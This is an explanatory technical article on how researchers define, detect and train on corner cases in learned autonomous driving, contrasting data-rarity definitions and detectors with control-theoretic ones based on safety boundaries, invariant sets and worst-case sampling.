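# Corner cases in learned autonomous driving: how to define them, collect them and train on them

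## Learned driving systems and the problem of corner cases

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver. Engineers once wrote most of that software by hand, but they now train large parts of it on recorded and simulated driving. The trained systems cope well with ordinary traffic. By common account, they fail mostly in infrequent situations, which engineers call corner cases, but researchers disagree about how to define the term. On 22 September 2025, for example, a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, lists this as the first known event of its kind. School buses are common and the car had almost stopped, so the event is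 a corner case under some definitions but not others.

### How an automated driving system works

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a pipeline. Sensors collect raw data. Localisation software uses these data and a stored map to locate the ego vehicle, meaning the vehicle whose driving software is being trained or tested. Perception software finds the drivable road and the objects on it, and estimates each object's position and speed. Prediction software forecasts the paths of other road users over the next several seconds. A planner then chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

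Developers combine sensors because each has weaknesses. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar measures distance with laser light to capture precise three-dimensional shape. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust.

In a modular pipeline, any stage may mix hand-written code with machine learning, and engineers can repair one stage without touching the others. But problems arise where one stage passes information to the next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a perception module may score well on detecting objects and still miss what the planner needs. Hand-written driving rules are also limited because no team can write one for every situation on the road. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe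 engineers spending years on special rules for rare events that human drivers handle by intuition.

End-to-end learning trains the whole chain together. Training measures how far the system departs from the desired driving behaviour, then adjusts every part of the network to reduce the difference, including the parts that first process the camera images. Tesla took this route in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, in which a single network replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code. The company's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the modular approach had been much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult", as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports. The term "end-to-end" is now used loosely. Guan and colleagues apply it even to systems that keep recognisable intermediate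 outputs, such as a map of occupied space, as long as training ties those outputs to the final driving plan.

Waymo's system is mixed in this way. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together) that helps interpret unusual scenes, and a learned decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. A separate, partly learned layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it and enforces fixed limits from physics and traffic law. Learned components therefore do most of the perceiving, predicting and planning in both companies' cars.

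In hand-written driving software, an overlooked situation is a missing rule, and an engineer can look for it in the code. A neural network has no list of rules to read. Its behavior in an unfamiliar scene depends on what it learned from other scenes, and developers often find out what it will do only by running it.

Cars share this difficulty with other machines. A cyber-physical system is a physical system whose computers monitor and control it in a continuous feedback loop. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2026 literature survey, gives autonomous vehicles, robots and smart factories as examples. Such a system is called learning-enabled if software trained on data does at least part of the controlling. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) puts self-driving cars, drones and embodied robots in this class.

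### State, disturbance, policy and reinforcement learning

Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car on a motorway. Both travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 40 metres apart. The two speeds and the gap make up the state, the set of numbers that describe the system at one moment. The driving software sets the action, which here is how hard to accelerate or brake. It does not control how the car in front brakes or how slippery the road is. Control engineers call such outside influences disturbances.

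Suppose the car in front brakes to a standstill and the ego vehicle starts to brake one second later. Both cars brake equally hard from the same speed, so the gap shrinks by the 30 metres that the ego vehicle covers in that second. From a gap of 40 metres, the ego vehicle stops with 10 metres to spare. From 31 metres it would have only one metre to spare, and a damp patch under its tyres could cause a crash. Neither starting state breaks any safety limit when it occurs, but the car can absorb less disturbance from the shorter gap.

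Cao, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-model-guided Worst-case Sampling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the step from one state to the next as

s(k+1) = A·s(k) + B·a(k) + f(s(k), a(k))

where s(k) is the state at time step k and a(k) is the action. The matrix A describes how the state would change with no action at all: the gap shrinks whenever the ego vehicle is the faster of the two. B describes the effect of the action, such as the speed that the car loses by braking. The last term, f, is the unknown mismatch between the model and the real machine, and in the motorway example it would include any loss of grip that the model ignores.

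A policy is the rule that maps what the system observes to an action. In learned driving it is usually a neural network that takes in camera images or a list of gaps and speeds and outputs a planned path or a braking command. Developers train it in two main ways. In imitation learning, they adjust the network until it predicts what human drivers did in recorded traffic. In reinforcement learning, the policy drives by trial and error, normally in a simulator, and receives a reward. On the motorway, the reward might be a small credit for each metre of progress, a deduction for harsh braking and a very large deduction for a collision. Over many trial runs, called episodes, the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that brought higher rewards. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the policy during training or afterwards, such as never letting the gap reach zero.

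Many developers use imitation learning first and reinforcement learning second. Nebot and Berrio Perez say this is because human driving data contain few examples of rare situations and show people reacting to them inconsistently. Guan and colleagues give another reason. A policy that strays slightly from a human's path enters states that human drivers seldom recorded, where it makes more errors, and the errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. They find that reinforcement learning is less common than imitation in end-to-end research and is most useful for teaching a policy to recover from its own mistakes.

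What a policy learns by trial and error also depends on where the trials begin. If a simulator draws the starting gap uniformly between 5 and 200 metres, only about one episode in forty begins between 30 and 35 metres, where a small difference in grip can decide the outcome. Cao and colleagues observe that researchers usually start every episode from one fixed state or from uniformly drawn states, and argue that both practices overlook the cases most critical to safety.

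### Corner cases and edge cases in engineering

The term "corner case" comes from hardware and software testing, where engineers test a device over a range of operating conditions, each with a permitted minimum and maximum. For two conditions, such as temperature and supply voltage, the range is a rectangle, and at each corner both conditions are at an extreme. For n conditions the shape has 2ⁿ corners, so ten conditions give 1,024 corners and twenty give more than a million. In this older usage, an edge case has one condition at its limit, and a corner case has several at their limits at once. A loudspeaker that distorts at full volume has an edge-case fault. One that distorts only when volume, bass and humidity are all at their permitted maximums has a corner-case fault.

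Testers can seldom try every combination of parameter values. Most software bugs involve only one or two parameters, so a common compromise is to test every pair of values and accept the risk from larger combinations. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) define corner cases as combinations of normal operating parameters. Their example, the standard one for driving, combines four conditions: an iced road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers should expect each of these, but they are harder to handle together because they interact. Ice lengthens the stopping distance, glare can hide the pedestrian from the cameras, and the surrounding traffic leaves no room to swerve.

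The same three authors define an edge case as a rare situation that still needs "specific design attention". The icy street qualifies only if the combination affects the system's behaviour in some new way. If the car handles it without special work, the scene is a corner case but not an edge case. Light haze can be an edge case if it makes the perception software fail, even though it is unremarkable to a human driver and not an extreme combination of conditions. By definition, an edge case stops being one once engineers have found it and dealt with it.

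ARCADE's workshop notes, *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), quote a 2019 specification from DIN and SAE that draws a different distinction between corner cases and edge cases. It still defines a corner case as a combination of two or more parameter values that are each within the system's capabilities but together form a rare condition that challenges them. In an edge case, the difficulty comes from the extreme values or mere presence of one or more parameters. Workshop participants complained that different communities used the terms inconsistently, and one noted that an edge case for one vehicle model might not be one for another.

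Usage is looser still in machine learning, where some authors treat the two terms as synonyms. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) calls data corner cases if they are infrequent or represent a critical situation, which are quite different properties. Koopman's 2026 essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, even if it is common on the road. He accepts that this makes any driving mistake not caused by an equipment defect an edge case by definition. That is a useful warning to companies that excuse an incident as a rare event. But it also makes the statement that learned cars fail in edge cases true whatever happens, so engineers cannot use it to work out where to look for the next failure.

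### The open problem

Cao and colleagues write that incidents with learning-enabled machines such as self-driving cars often occur in infrequent corner cases. In control theory, these are states close to the safety boundary, where a slight disturbance or fault can take the system out of control. Training on such states should, intuitively, produce a safer policy, but they write that in safe reinforcement learning "how to define those corner cases and how to use them" remains unclear. They place these cases on the surface of a safety envelope, a region of states computed from a simplified physical model.

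The evidence cited for the claim about incidents is weak. Cao and colleagues cite the paper by Bogdoll and colleagues, a news story about a Waymo car that stopped rush-hour traffic in San Francisco, and another about the first crash that a Google self-driving car caused. Two events and a paper on how to describe corner cases cannot establish what share of incidents happens in rare situations.

The meaning also shifts between the claim about incidents and the appeal to control theory, from how often a situation arises ("infrequent") to how little room it leaves ("close to the safety boundary"). A car following at 31 metres on the motorway is in everyday traffic but has almost no room. A horse standing beside the road half a kilometre ahead may be missing from all the training data, but the car has ample distance to stop.

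Researchers define "corner case" in three ways. In much of machine learning, it is a situation that is rare in or absent from the training data. Control theorists mean a state from which a small disturbance makes an accident unavoidable. Others, mostly people who test vehicles, mean a situation that a car could physically get through but that the system under test gets wrong.

The choice of definition determines what a developer collects, trains on and tests. In the icy street example, a developer who thinks in terms of data searches the fleet's recordings for icy, sunlit, crowded streets and adds them to the training set. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define a corner case as an observation whose probability under the training data is close to zero. They conclude that it stops being a corner case once the training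 set contains similar examples, but the ice is still just as slippery. Someone working from control theory would instead calculate the speeds and distances from which the car can still stop on ice, start training episodes near that limit and test there with the worst disturbances the design allows. A tester looking for one system's failures would run the current software through many variants of the street and keep those in which it crashed but a better driver would not have. The tester would have to repeat the search after every software release, because a new version can fail in different situations.

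Some well-known dangers are corner cases under one definition but not under another. Schmidt and colleagues discuss a stock example from earlier work, the pedestrian who jumps out from behind a parked car. They treat it as risky but known, because the difficulty is the short time to react, which more pictures of pedestrians would not lengthen. For a control theorist, the scene is a corner case because of that short reaction time.

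## Corner cases as rare or unfamiliar data

Researchers in machine perception, such as Heidecker (2022) in *Detecting Corner Case in the Context of Highly Automated Driving*, mostly define a corner case by what the training data lack. This definition fits the way networks learn, and a developer can apply it to any collection of recordings because it needs no model of the car's brakes or the road surface.

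### Why rare examples count for little in training

Training usually minimises the average loss over all examples,

L = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(i)

where ℓ(i) measures the error on example i and N is the number of examples. Suppose the training set has 10 million camera frames, and ten of them show a loose horse on the road. The network gets those ten badly wrong, with a loss of 100 on each, and has a loss of about 0.1 on every other frame. The horses then add only 10 × 100 / 10,000,000 = 0.0001 to the average. Improving the ordinary frames by a tenth of one per cent would lower the average as much as getting every horse right. If the algorithm works through the data in batches of 100 frames, at most ten of the 100,000 batches contain a horse.

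The loss function affects this balance. *Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues, 2022) points out that squared error gives outliers far more weight than the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors. Developers can also change the mix of examples. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) suggests oversampling, or repeating the rare frames during training. If each horse frame appeared 1,000 times, the ten would contribute about 0.1 to the average, as much as all the ordinary frames together. A third option is to weight errors by how dangerous they are. But to repeat the ten frames, a developer must first find them among 10 million, so much of the research on this definition concerns detectors.

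### Rare, novel and out-of-distribution

A scene can be unfamiliar because it is rare, novel or out of distribution. The loose horse is rare because it appears in the data only ten times. A kangaroo is novel if no training frame shows one. Data are out of distribution when they come from conditions unlike those in training, as when a system trained on dry streets in daylight has to drive through snow. Every frame then looks different, even if it shows the same kinds of cars and pedestrians. Repeating existing frames can help only with the horse. Handling the kangaroo or the snow requires new or artificially altered images, or a detector that warns of unfamiliar input.

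The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines out-of-distribution data as samples from any distribution other than the training one, but notes that most work tries to detect only new classes of object, known as semantic shift. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. Schmidt and colleagues base two kinds of corner case on this distinction. Let P be the distribution of the training data, x an image and y its labels. A semantic corner case has P(y) ≈ 0 although the image as a whole looks familiar. A covariate corner case has P(x) ≈ 0 although P(y) > 0. Their example is a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 cities that includes neither aeroplanes nor bad weather. For that network, an aeroplane is a semantic corner case and fog is a covariate one.

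Taken literally, P(x) ≈ 0 describes nearly every new camera frame. Two frames practically never match pixel for pixel, so a new frame almost always has zero probability under a finite list of training frames. Schmidt and colleagues instead compare features, which are numbers that the network computes from each image, and count a frame as unfamiliar if its features lie far from those of the training frames. Which frames qualify as corner cases then depends on the choice of features and on the cut-off the engineer sets.

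### Scoring video by prediction error

In an early and influential definition, Bolte and colleagues say a corner case exists if there is a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern automated driving system cannot predict. They reason that a system will respond adequately to anything it can predict, however abnormal. The object and its location must also be relevant because some unpredictable things seldom matter to the driver, such as an aircraft that suddenly enters the picture or a pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the car's path.

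Their detector turns the definition into a score for each video frame:

1. A segmentation network assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, sky or person. Eight classes of movable things count as relevant: people, riders, cars, trucks, buses, trains, motorcycles and bicycles.
2. A second network receives the preceding frames and predicts the current one. The detector blurs the predicted and the real frame, because fine detail otherwise produces large errors in ordinary scenes. It then subtracts one from the other to get an error e(i) at each pixel i.
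3. The detector sets the error to zero at every pixel outside the eight relevant classes, so that swaying branches, for example, have no effect.
4. It squares the remaining errors, weights them by height in the picture and adds them up: ε′ = Σ e(i)² · (1 − h(i)/(H − 1)). Here h(i) is the pixel's row, counted from the bottom, and H is the number of rows. The weight falls from 1 in the bottom row to 0 in the top row, on the assumption that things lower in the picture are closer.
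5. It rescales the totals so that the lowest in a set of frames becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Frames above a chosen threshold count as corner cases.

The prediction network worked on images with 256 rows, so an error on a pedestrian has a weight of 0.80 in row 50 and 0.41 in row 150.

Bolte and colleagues ran the detector on a demonstration video from Cityscapes. The detector gave its highest score to a woman who suddenly crossed the road on a bend. It gave medium to high scores to a car that turned right while the ego vehicle moved left to pass it, and to a nearby oncoming car. The woman is a convincing corner case, but oncoming cars are common. This one scored highly because the prediction network, trained on only two other videos, predicted it badly. Bolte and colleagues knew of no dataset with labelled corner cases, so they could not measure how many the detector missed or how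 often it raised false alarms.

The score has two limitations. If the detector rescales over a single recording, some frame always scores 1, even on an uneventful drive. The segmentation network also has no class for unknown objects, so it assigns each of them to one of its existing classes. If it labels a strange animal as vegetation, step 3 deletes the error and the detector misses the kind of novelty it should find.

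### The taxonomy by level

Much of the later work sorts corner cases by the level at which something is unusual. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) orders these levels by expected difficulty of detection, from easiest to hardest.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Some or all of the image is unusable | A leaf lands on the windscreen, or the setting sun blinds the camera |
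| Domain | The surroundings as a whole differ from the training data | A car from continental Europe drives in Britain, where traffic keeps left |
| Object | An unknown kind of object appears | A bear stands in a residential street |
| Scene | Known objects appear in an unusual place or number | A tree lies on a city street after a storm, or a demonstration fills the road |
| Scenario | A pattern of events develops over several images | A person steps into the road from behind a parked construction trailer |

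They advise against training detectors for the upper levels on examples of corner cases, because such a detector would find only similar ones. Most of the methods they recommend learn what normal driving looks like and flag departures from it.

At the scenario level, the criteria include danger as well as rarity. Breitenstein and colleagues call a scenario anomalous if it is both unfamiliar and dangerous, and novel if it is unfamiliar but harmless, such as joining a motorway for the first time. They also include "risky" scenarios, which are present in the training data. One example is overtaking a cyclist, which qualifies only because it could end in a collision.

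Their scene-level examples include a rush-hour traffic jam, which they class as an unusual quantity of known objects. Schmidt and colleagues object to calling jams anomalies, because BMW and Daimler sold automated driving systems that worked only in traffic jams. For a network trained on traffic-jam data, a jam is the normal case. Whether a scene is unfamiliar therefore depends on the dataset, which supports the data-based view in general but counts against any fixed list of examples.

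In *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021), Heidecker and colleagues extended the taxonomy to radar and lidar and grouped its levels into a sensor layer, a content layer for single images and a temporal layer for sequences. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), by Bogdoll and colleagues, lists matching examples for each sensor, such as a dead pixel in a camera and a laser error in a lidar. Heidecker and colleagues also added a method layer for cases in which a model reaches its limits, for example because its training data were incomplete. Developers identify these cases by running the model, so they belong more to the search for one system's failures than to the study of rare data.

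Rösch and colleagues extended the idea to trajectories, the paths that road users follow over time. A car that runs a red light may follow an ordinary path, and only the state of the light makes it abnormal. Their taxonomy therefore sorts cases by the data needed to recognise them: the road user's own path, other road users' paths, the surroundings, or all of these. It also sorts them by cause, such as faulty perception, a risky decision, a burst tyre or ice, which gives 31 categories in total. For example, if a driver brakes hard after noticing too late that the car ahead is slowing, the cause is faulty perception and the case shows in the driver's own path. Causes often overlap, so Rösch and colleagues accept that one event may need several labels. If a driver blinded by low winter sun takes another car's right of way, the cause could be the light, poor observation or a willingness to take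 risks.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Schmidt and colleagues tested how well a network trained on Cityscapes can recognise unfamiliar conditions. Their detector averages the network's features over each image and measures how densely the training images cluster around the result. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so chance gives 50%. The detector reached 99.8% on Indian streets and 99.9% on a set with fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Averaging the network's uncertainty over all pixels worked much worse. For one of the two networks they tried, it scored 9.5% on the Indian streets, which means it usually ranked the unfamiliar image as the more familiar one.

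Artificial fog was harder to detect, with an AUROC of 67.8% for the lightest fog, 87.2% for medium fog and 98.5% for the thickest. As the fog thickened, the better network's segmentation score, which measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones, fell from 75.8% to 68.5%. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the detector mainly misses fog that does little harm. This conclusion is reassuring, but it is based on only three levels of one kind of disturbance.

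Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that many detectors wrongly treat a network's uncertainty, or an image's distance from the training images in feature space, as evidence that the image comes from a different distribution. A network can be uncertain about a blurred but common scene, and features learned for one task may not capture what is new about an image. They find that larger models and more data do not remove these errors. The objection applies to Schmidt and colleagues' detector, which relies on features learned from familiar streets.

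An unfamiliar image also does not necessarily cause a mistake. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticises researchers who say they want to catch a classifier's errors but test only whether their method recognises outliers. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to find out-of-distribution data did worse at finding errors. *Corner Case Data Description and Detection* (Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues, 2021) tries to combine the two aims. It defines corner cases as inputs that a network misclassifies or would misclassify after a slight change, but detects them by how far the network's internal activations differ from those on training data. It tests the method on handwritten digits and industrial data, not on driving.

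Prediction error, the basis of the 2019 detector, is in use again with world models, networks that predict how a scene will develop. *Dreamcatcher* (2026) measures the error on a video model's features rather than on raw pixels. This should reduce the sensitivity to fine detail that Bolte and colleagues used blurring to address, but a high error still does not guarantee that something physically unexpected happened. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports that changing an object's colour raised the error of such models even though nothing physical had changed. Some developers use the error while the car is driving. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses it to reject faulty sensor data in simulated driving, and *EditWM* (2026) forecasts how a scene would normally evolve, then corrects what the forecast misses.

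Language models that accept images or video offer another approach, because they can describe a scene without a fixed list of classes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests them on real scenes in which familiar things combine misleadingly, such as a truck carrying traffic lights. However, their descriptions can be badly wrong. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026), LLaVA-Next-Video was given a clip of a motorcycle hitting a car door that had suddenly opened, and it described a car running a red light, which did not happen. Google's Gemini-3-Flash missed a motorcycle riding against the traffic and described an illegal U-turn instead. These two examples don't establish an error rate, but a developer who searched recordings using such descriptions would file both clips under the wrong event.

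### Danger and relevance

Because training minimises average loss, a network may perform badly on rare scenes, but those scenes are not necessarily dangerous. Everyday traffic can be dangerous too, as with the car following at 31 metres on the motorway. Researchers who start from data often select dangerous scenes anyway. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies and describes corner cases as the highest-risk data. *Addressing Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests predictions of other vehicles' paths on sudden changes in driving, and calls such changes prevalent in real traffic.

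Researchers usually respond by requiring relevance as well as rarity. Rösch and colleagues define a corner case in trajectory data as highly relevant, mostly very rare and anomalous, and say that relevance depends mainly on the task. They give the example of a pedestrian who stops in the middle of the road to tie her shoes. Her path is a corner case for someone training a network to predict how pedestrians move, wherever the nearest car is, but for someone concerned with safe driving it is a corner case only when a car is close. They conclude that relevance is difficult to define in general.

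In *What Does Really Count*, Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023) tried to calculate the relevance of each pixel by combining five criteria: how crowded the area is, how uncertain the network is, how unusual the object's position is, the time to collision, and the cost of injuries that could result from a mistake. Mistaking a pedestrian for empty road carries the highest cost, but they note that no generally accepted table of such costs exists.

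They also measured how much each level of the taxonomy lowered a segmentation network's score. Before weighting for relevance, the network scored 80.2% on the full Cityscapes validation set, 80.1% on images with unknown objects and 54.1% on images with domain shifts. Unknown objects, the classic corner case, made almost no difference. However, the test used only three images for each type, and a small object hardly affects a score for the whole image. Weighting the errors by relevance gave a similar result, with scores of 80.5% for unknown objects and 49.0% for domain shifts.

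Requiring relevance therefore makes danger part of the definition again, but the measures of it are crude. Bolte and colleagues use vertical position in the image. Breitenstein and colleagues use time to collision but assume that the car always travels at 50 km/h, which makes it a measure of distance. Both methods give a pedestrian 20 metres ahead the same weight for closeness at any speed. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops within about 4 metres from 30 km/h but needs about 48 metres from 100 km/h, not counting reaction time.

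## Corner cases as states near the safety boundary

Control theorists define a corner case by how little room a situation leaves. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead and has no space to swerve. Braking from speed v at a constant deceleration b takes a distance of

v² / (2b)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second is 40 metres from a stationary obstacle. On a dry road, where it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres, so it stops with 15 metres to spare. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres, so it will hit the obstacle at about 9 metres per second even if it brakes at once. The speed and the gap are the same on both roads, and the camera images might differ only in the shine of the asphalt, yet the crash is avoidable only on the dry road.

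For every speed there is a shortest gap from which the car can still stop. Plotted against speed, these gaps form a curve, the safety boundary for this problem. A corner case is a state just on the recoverable side of that boundary, regardless of how often cars get into it. With a gap of 27 metres on the dry road, for example, the car has two metres to spare, and a delay of a tenth of a second would use them up.

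### Safe sets and controlled invariant sets

The safe set contains all states that currently break no safety limit. In the braking example, that means every state with a gap greater than zero. The car on the wet road is therefore in the safe set at 40 metres and stays in it for another 2.8 seconds, until the impact. A monitor that checked only for a positive gap would raise the alarm too late. A fixed minimum gap would not work well either, because on the wet road the car needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second but 112.5 metres from 30.

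What an engineer needs is a set of states that the car never has to leave. Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, write x for the state, u for the control, d for the disturbance and F(x, u, d) for the next state. A set S is controlled invariant if

for every x in S, there is a u such that, for every allowed d, F(x, u, d) is in S.

The order of the conditions matters because the controller has to choose u before d is known, so the same u must work against every allowed disturbance. Since the next state is also in S, the same argument applies at every later step, and checking one step guarantees safety forever. The largest such set inside the safe set is called the maximal controlled invariant set, and its edge is the safety boundary in the strict sense.

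On the wet road, this set contains the states whose gap is at least v²/8. At 20 metres per second with a gap of 60 metres, the car needs 50 metres to stop and has 10 to spare. After one second of full braking, it is travelling at 16 metres per second with 42 metres left and needs 32 to stop, so it still has 10 to spare. If it coasts for that second instead, it has 40 metres left and needs 50, so it has left the set and cannot return, even though it has not yet broken any limit.

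The safety boundary depends on the range of disturbances that the engineer allows for. If the maximum braking deceleration could be anywhere between 4 and 8 metres per second squared, and the car cannot tell which value applies, then a car travelling at 20 metres per second with 40 metres to stop is outside the safe set, even on a dry day. No controller can guarantee safety from a state outside the set, but the car may still avoid a crash if conditions are favourable.

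The choice of braking limits also affects published results. In Chou and colleagues' model of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or a set distance behind the car in front, the lead car never brakes harder than 0.97 metres per second squared. The following car's braking force is capped for comfort, which works out at about 2.9 metres per second squared for its mass of 1,462 kg. Their figure for the brakes' physical limit corresponds to about 7.9. An emergency stop could therefore prevent a collision from some states outside their safe set. Their guarantee for states inside the set no longer holds if the lead car makes an emergency stop.

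### Corner cases with proof that safety was possible

Falsification is the search for a starting state and disturbances that make a controller break its safety specification. Chou and colleagues point out that the obvious specification, "do not crash", is trivial to falsify. If a very slow car cuts in just ahead of a fast one, they will crash whatever the software does, so the developer learns nothing about it. An engineer could exclude such cases by setting a minimum cut-in distance, but the right minimum depends on both cars' speeds.

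An "interesting" corner case consists of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances that together lead to a safety violation, plus a certificate that the violation was avoidable. A starting state inside the controlled invariant set provides that certificate, because from there some controller could have kept the car safe against any sequence of allowed disturbances. Ordinary falsification tools find violations without establishing whether a better controller would have prevented them.

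The hardest starts that still carry a certificate lie on the boundary of the set. Chou and colleagues represent the set as a union of polyhedra, which are solid shapes with flat faces, and sample its boundary in three steps:

1. They spread sample points over all the state variables except one. For cruise control, these could be the two cars' speeds.
2. They hold those values fixed and calculate, for each polyhedron, the range of the remaining variable (here the gap) that lies inside it.
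3. They keep the end points of these ranges and discard any that fall in the interior of another polyhedron.

In the braking example, fixing the speed at 20 metres per second on the wet road gives a boundary point at 50 metres, and fixing it at 10 gives one at 12.5. Equal steps in speed give points that lie farther apart where the boundary curve is steep, which in this example means at high speed. Chou and colleagues mention other methods that spread points more evenly over a surface.

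A hard start does not by itself reveal a bad controller, because the car in front might happen to drive gently. Chou and colleagues choose the disturbances by solving a second problem, the dual game, in which the disturbance and the controller swap roles. The disturbance now tries to force the system into an unsafe state whatever the controller does. They work backwards from the unsafe states. If L(i) is the set of states already known to be lost, the next set is

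L(i+1) = {x : there is a d such that, for every u, A·x + B·u + E·d + K is in L(i)}

Here A and B have the same roles as in the earlier linear model, E describes the effect of the disturbance, and K is a constant.

The braking example shows how the lost region grows. Assume that the wet road is the only disturbance and that each step lasts one second. L(0) contains the states with no gap left. A car braking fully from 20 metres per second still travels 18 metres in the first second, so at that speed every gap up to 18 metres is lost one step before impact. The limit rises to 32 metres two steps before impact, and then to 42, 48 and 50 metres with each further step. The car stops after five seconds, so the region stops growing. The 40-metre gap joins the lost states at the third step, which fits the 2.8 seconds to impact.

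In the full game, the calculation also stores a winning disturbance for each lost state, such as an acceleration of the car in front. A test starts the car on the boundary of the controlled invariant set, where safety is still possible. If the controller under test always picks a suitable action, no allowed disturbance can force a violation. If a mistake by the controller takes the car into the lost region, the stored disturbances force a violation, and the developer knows that the controller is at fault.

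Chou and colleagues sometimes have to approximate both sets conservatively, which may leave states that fall in neither. If a run starts in one of these states, they cannot tell whether safety was possible. When a run passes through states where no winning disturbance is available, they heuristically choose the disturbance that pushes the state furthest towards the outside of the smallest ellipsoid enclosing the safe set.

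Chou and colleagues tried the method on cruise control and lane keeping, including Comma AI's open-source driving software. The method requires a model of the car but no knowledge of the controller's inner workings, so the same starting states can test a hand-written controller or a neural network.

The term "corner case" has two slightly different meanings here. Under the looser definition, an interesting corner case is a starting state from which staying safe is hard but not necessarily impossible. Such states depend only on the car, the road and the allowed disturbances, so they are the same for every controller. The stricter definition also requires a safety violation, so the same starting state can be a corner case for one controller and not for another.

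### An ellipsoid in place of the exact boundary

Cao and colleagues use a simpler shape. They start with a safety set given by upper and lower limits on the state. For a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, the limits are 0.5 metres of sideways error, 0.8 metres of height error and 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) of tilt. Inside this set they place a safety envelope,

Ω = {s : sᵀPs ≤ 1}

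where s is the state, measured from the point at which the controller tries to hold the machine, and P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The envelope is an ellipse in two dimensions and an ellipsoid in more. The quantity V(s) = sᵀPs is 0 at the target and 1 on the surface, so it combines errors in metres, radians and metres per second into one measure of how close the machine is to the edge.

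This shape comes from Lyapunov's stability theory, in which you prove that a system settles down by finding a quantity that shrinks at every step. Suppose a simple controller sets the action to F·s, where F is a fixed matrix. In the linear model, leaving out the unknown mismatch f, the next state is M·s, where M = A + B·F, and the next value of V is sᵀMᵀPMs. Cao and colleagues choose F and P together so that this is always less than α·sᵀPs for some α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9, a machine that starts on the surface, where V = 1, has V below 0.9 after one step and below 0.81 after two, so it cannot leave the envelope.

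The real machine moves to M·s + f instead, and the mismatch f can push V up. Near the target this is harmless, because V can rise and still stay below 1. On the surface, even a small outward push takes the machine out of the envelope. In Cao and colleagues' system, a neural network adds an action to F·s, and its output is hard to predict or verify. They therefore define a worst-case condition as any state on the surface, where sᵀPs = 1.

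To generate such states, they do not need to search. P has perpendicular axes, given by its eigenvectors, and along an axis with eigenvalue λ the ellipsoid reaches a distance of 1/√λ from the centre. In two dimensions, every point on the ellipse has the form

y₁ = sin θ / √λ₁,  y₂ = cos θ / √λ₂

for some angle θ. Suppose the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, so the ellipse reaches 0.5 along the first axis and 1 along the second. At 45 degrees, both the sine and the cosine are 0.707, which gives y₁ = 0.354 and y₂ = 0.707. The point lies on the boundary because 4 × 0.354² + 0.707² = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

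| Angle θ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.354 | 0.707 |
| 90° | 0.5 | 0 |
| 135° | 0.354 | −0.707 |

A final rotation converts these coordinates back into the original state variables. If the ellipse's axes already line up with those variables, for example speed error and position error, the rotation changes nothing.

A state with n variables needs n − 1 angles, so the number of samples grows quickly with n. With five values per angle, Cao and colleagues' formula gives 85 training runs per pass for a machine with four state variables and 327,685 for one with ten. Cao and colleagues therefore sample sparsely, and report that a few boundary states were enough in their experiments. Chou and colleagues' method has the same difficulty because it also spreads points over n − 1 dimensions.

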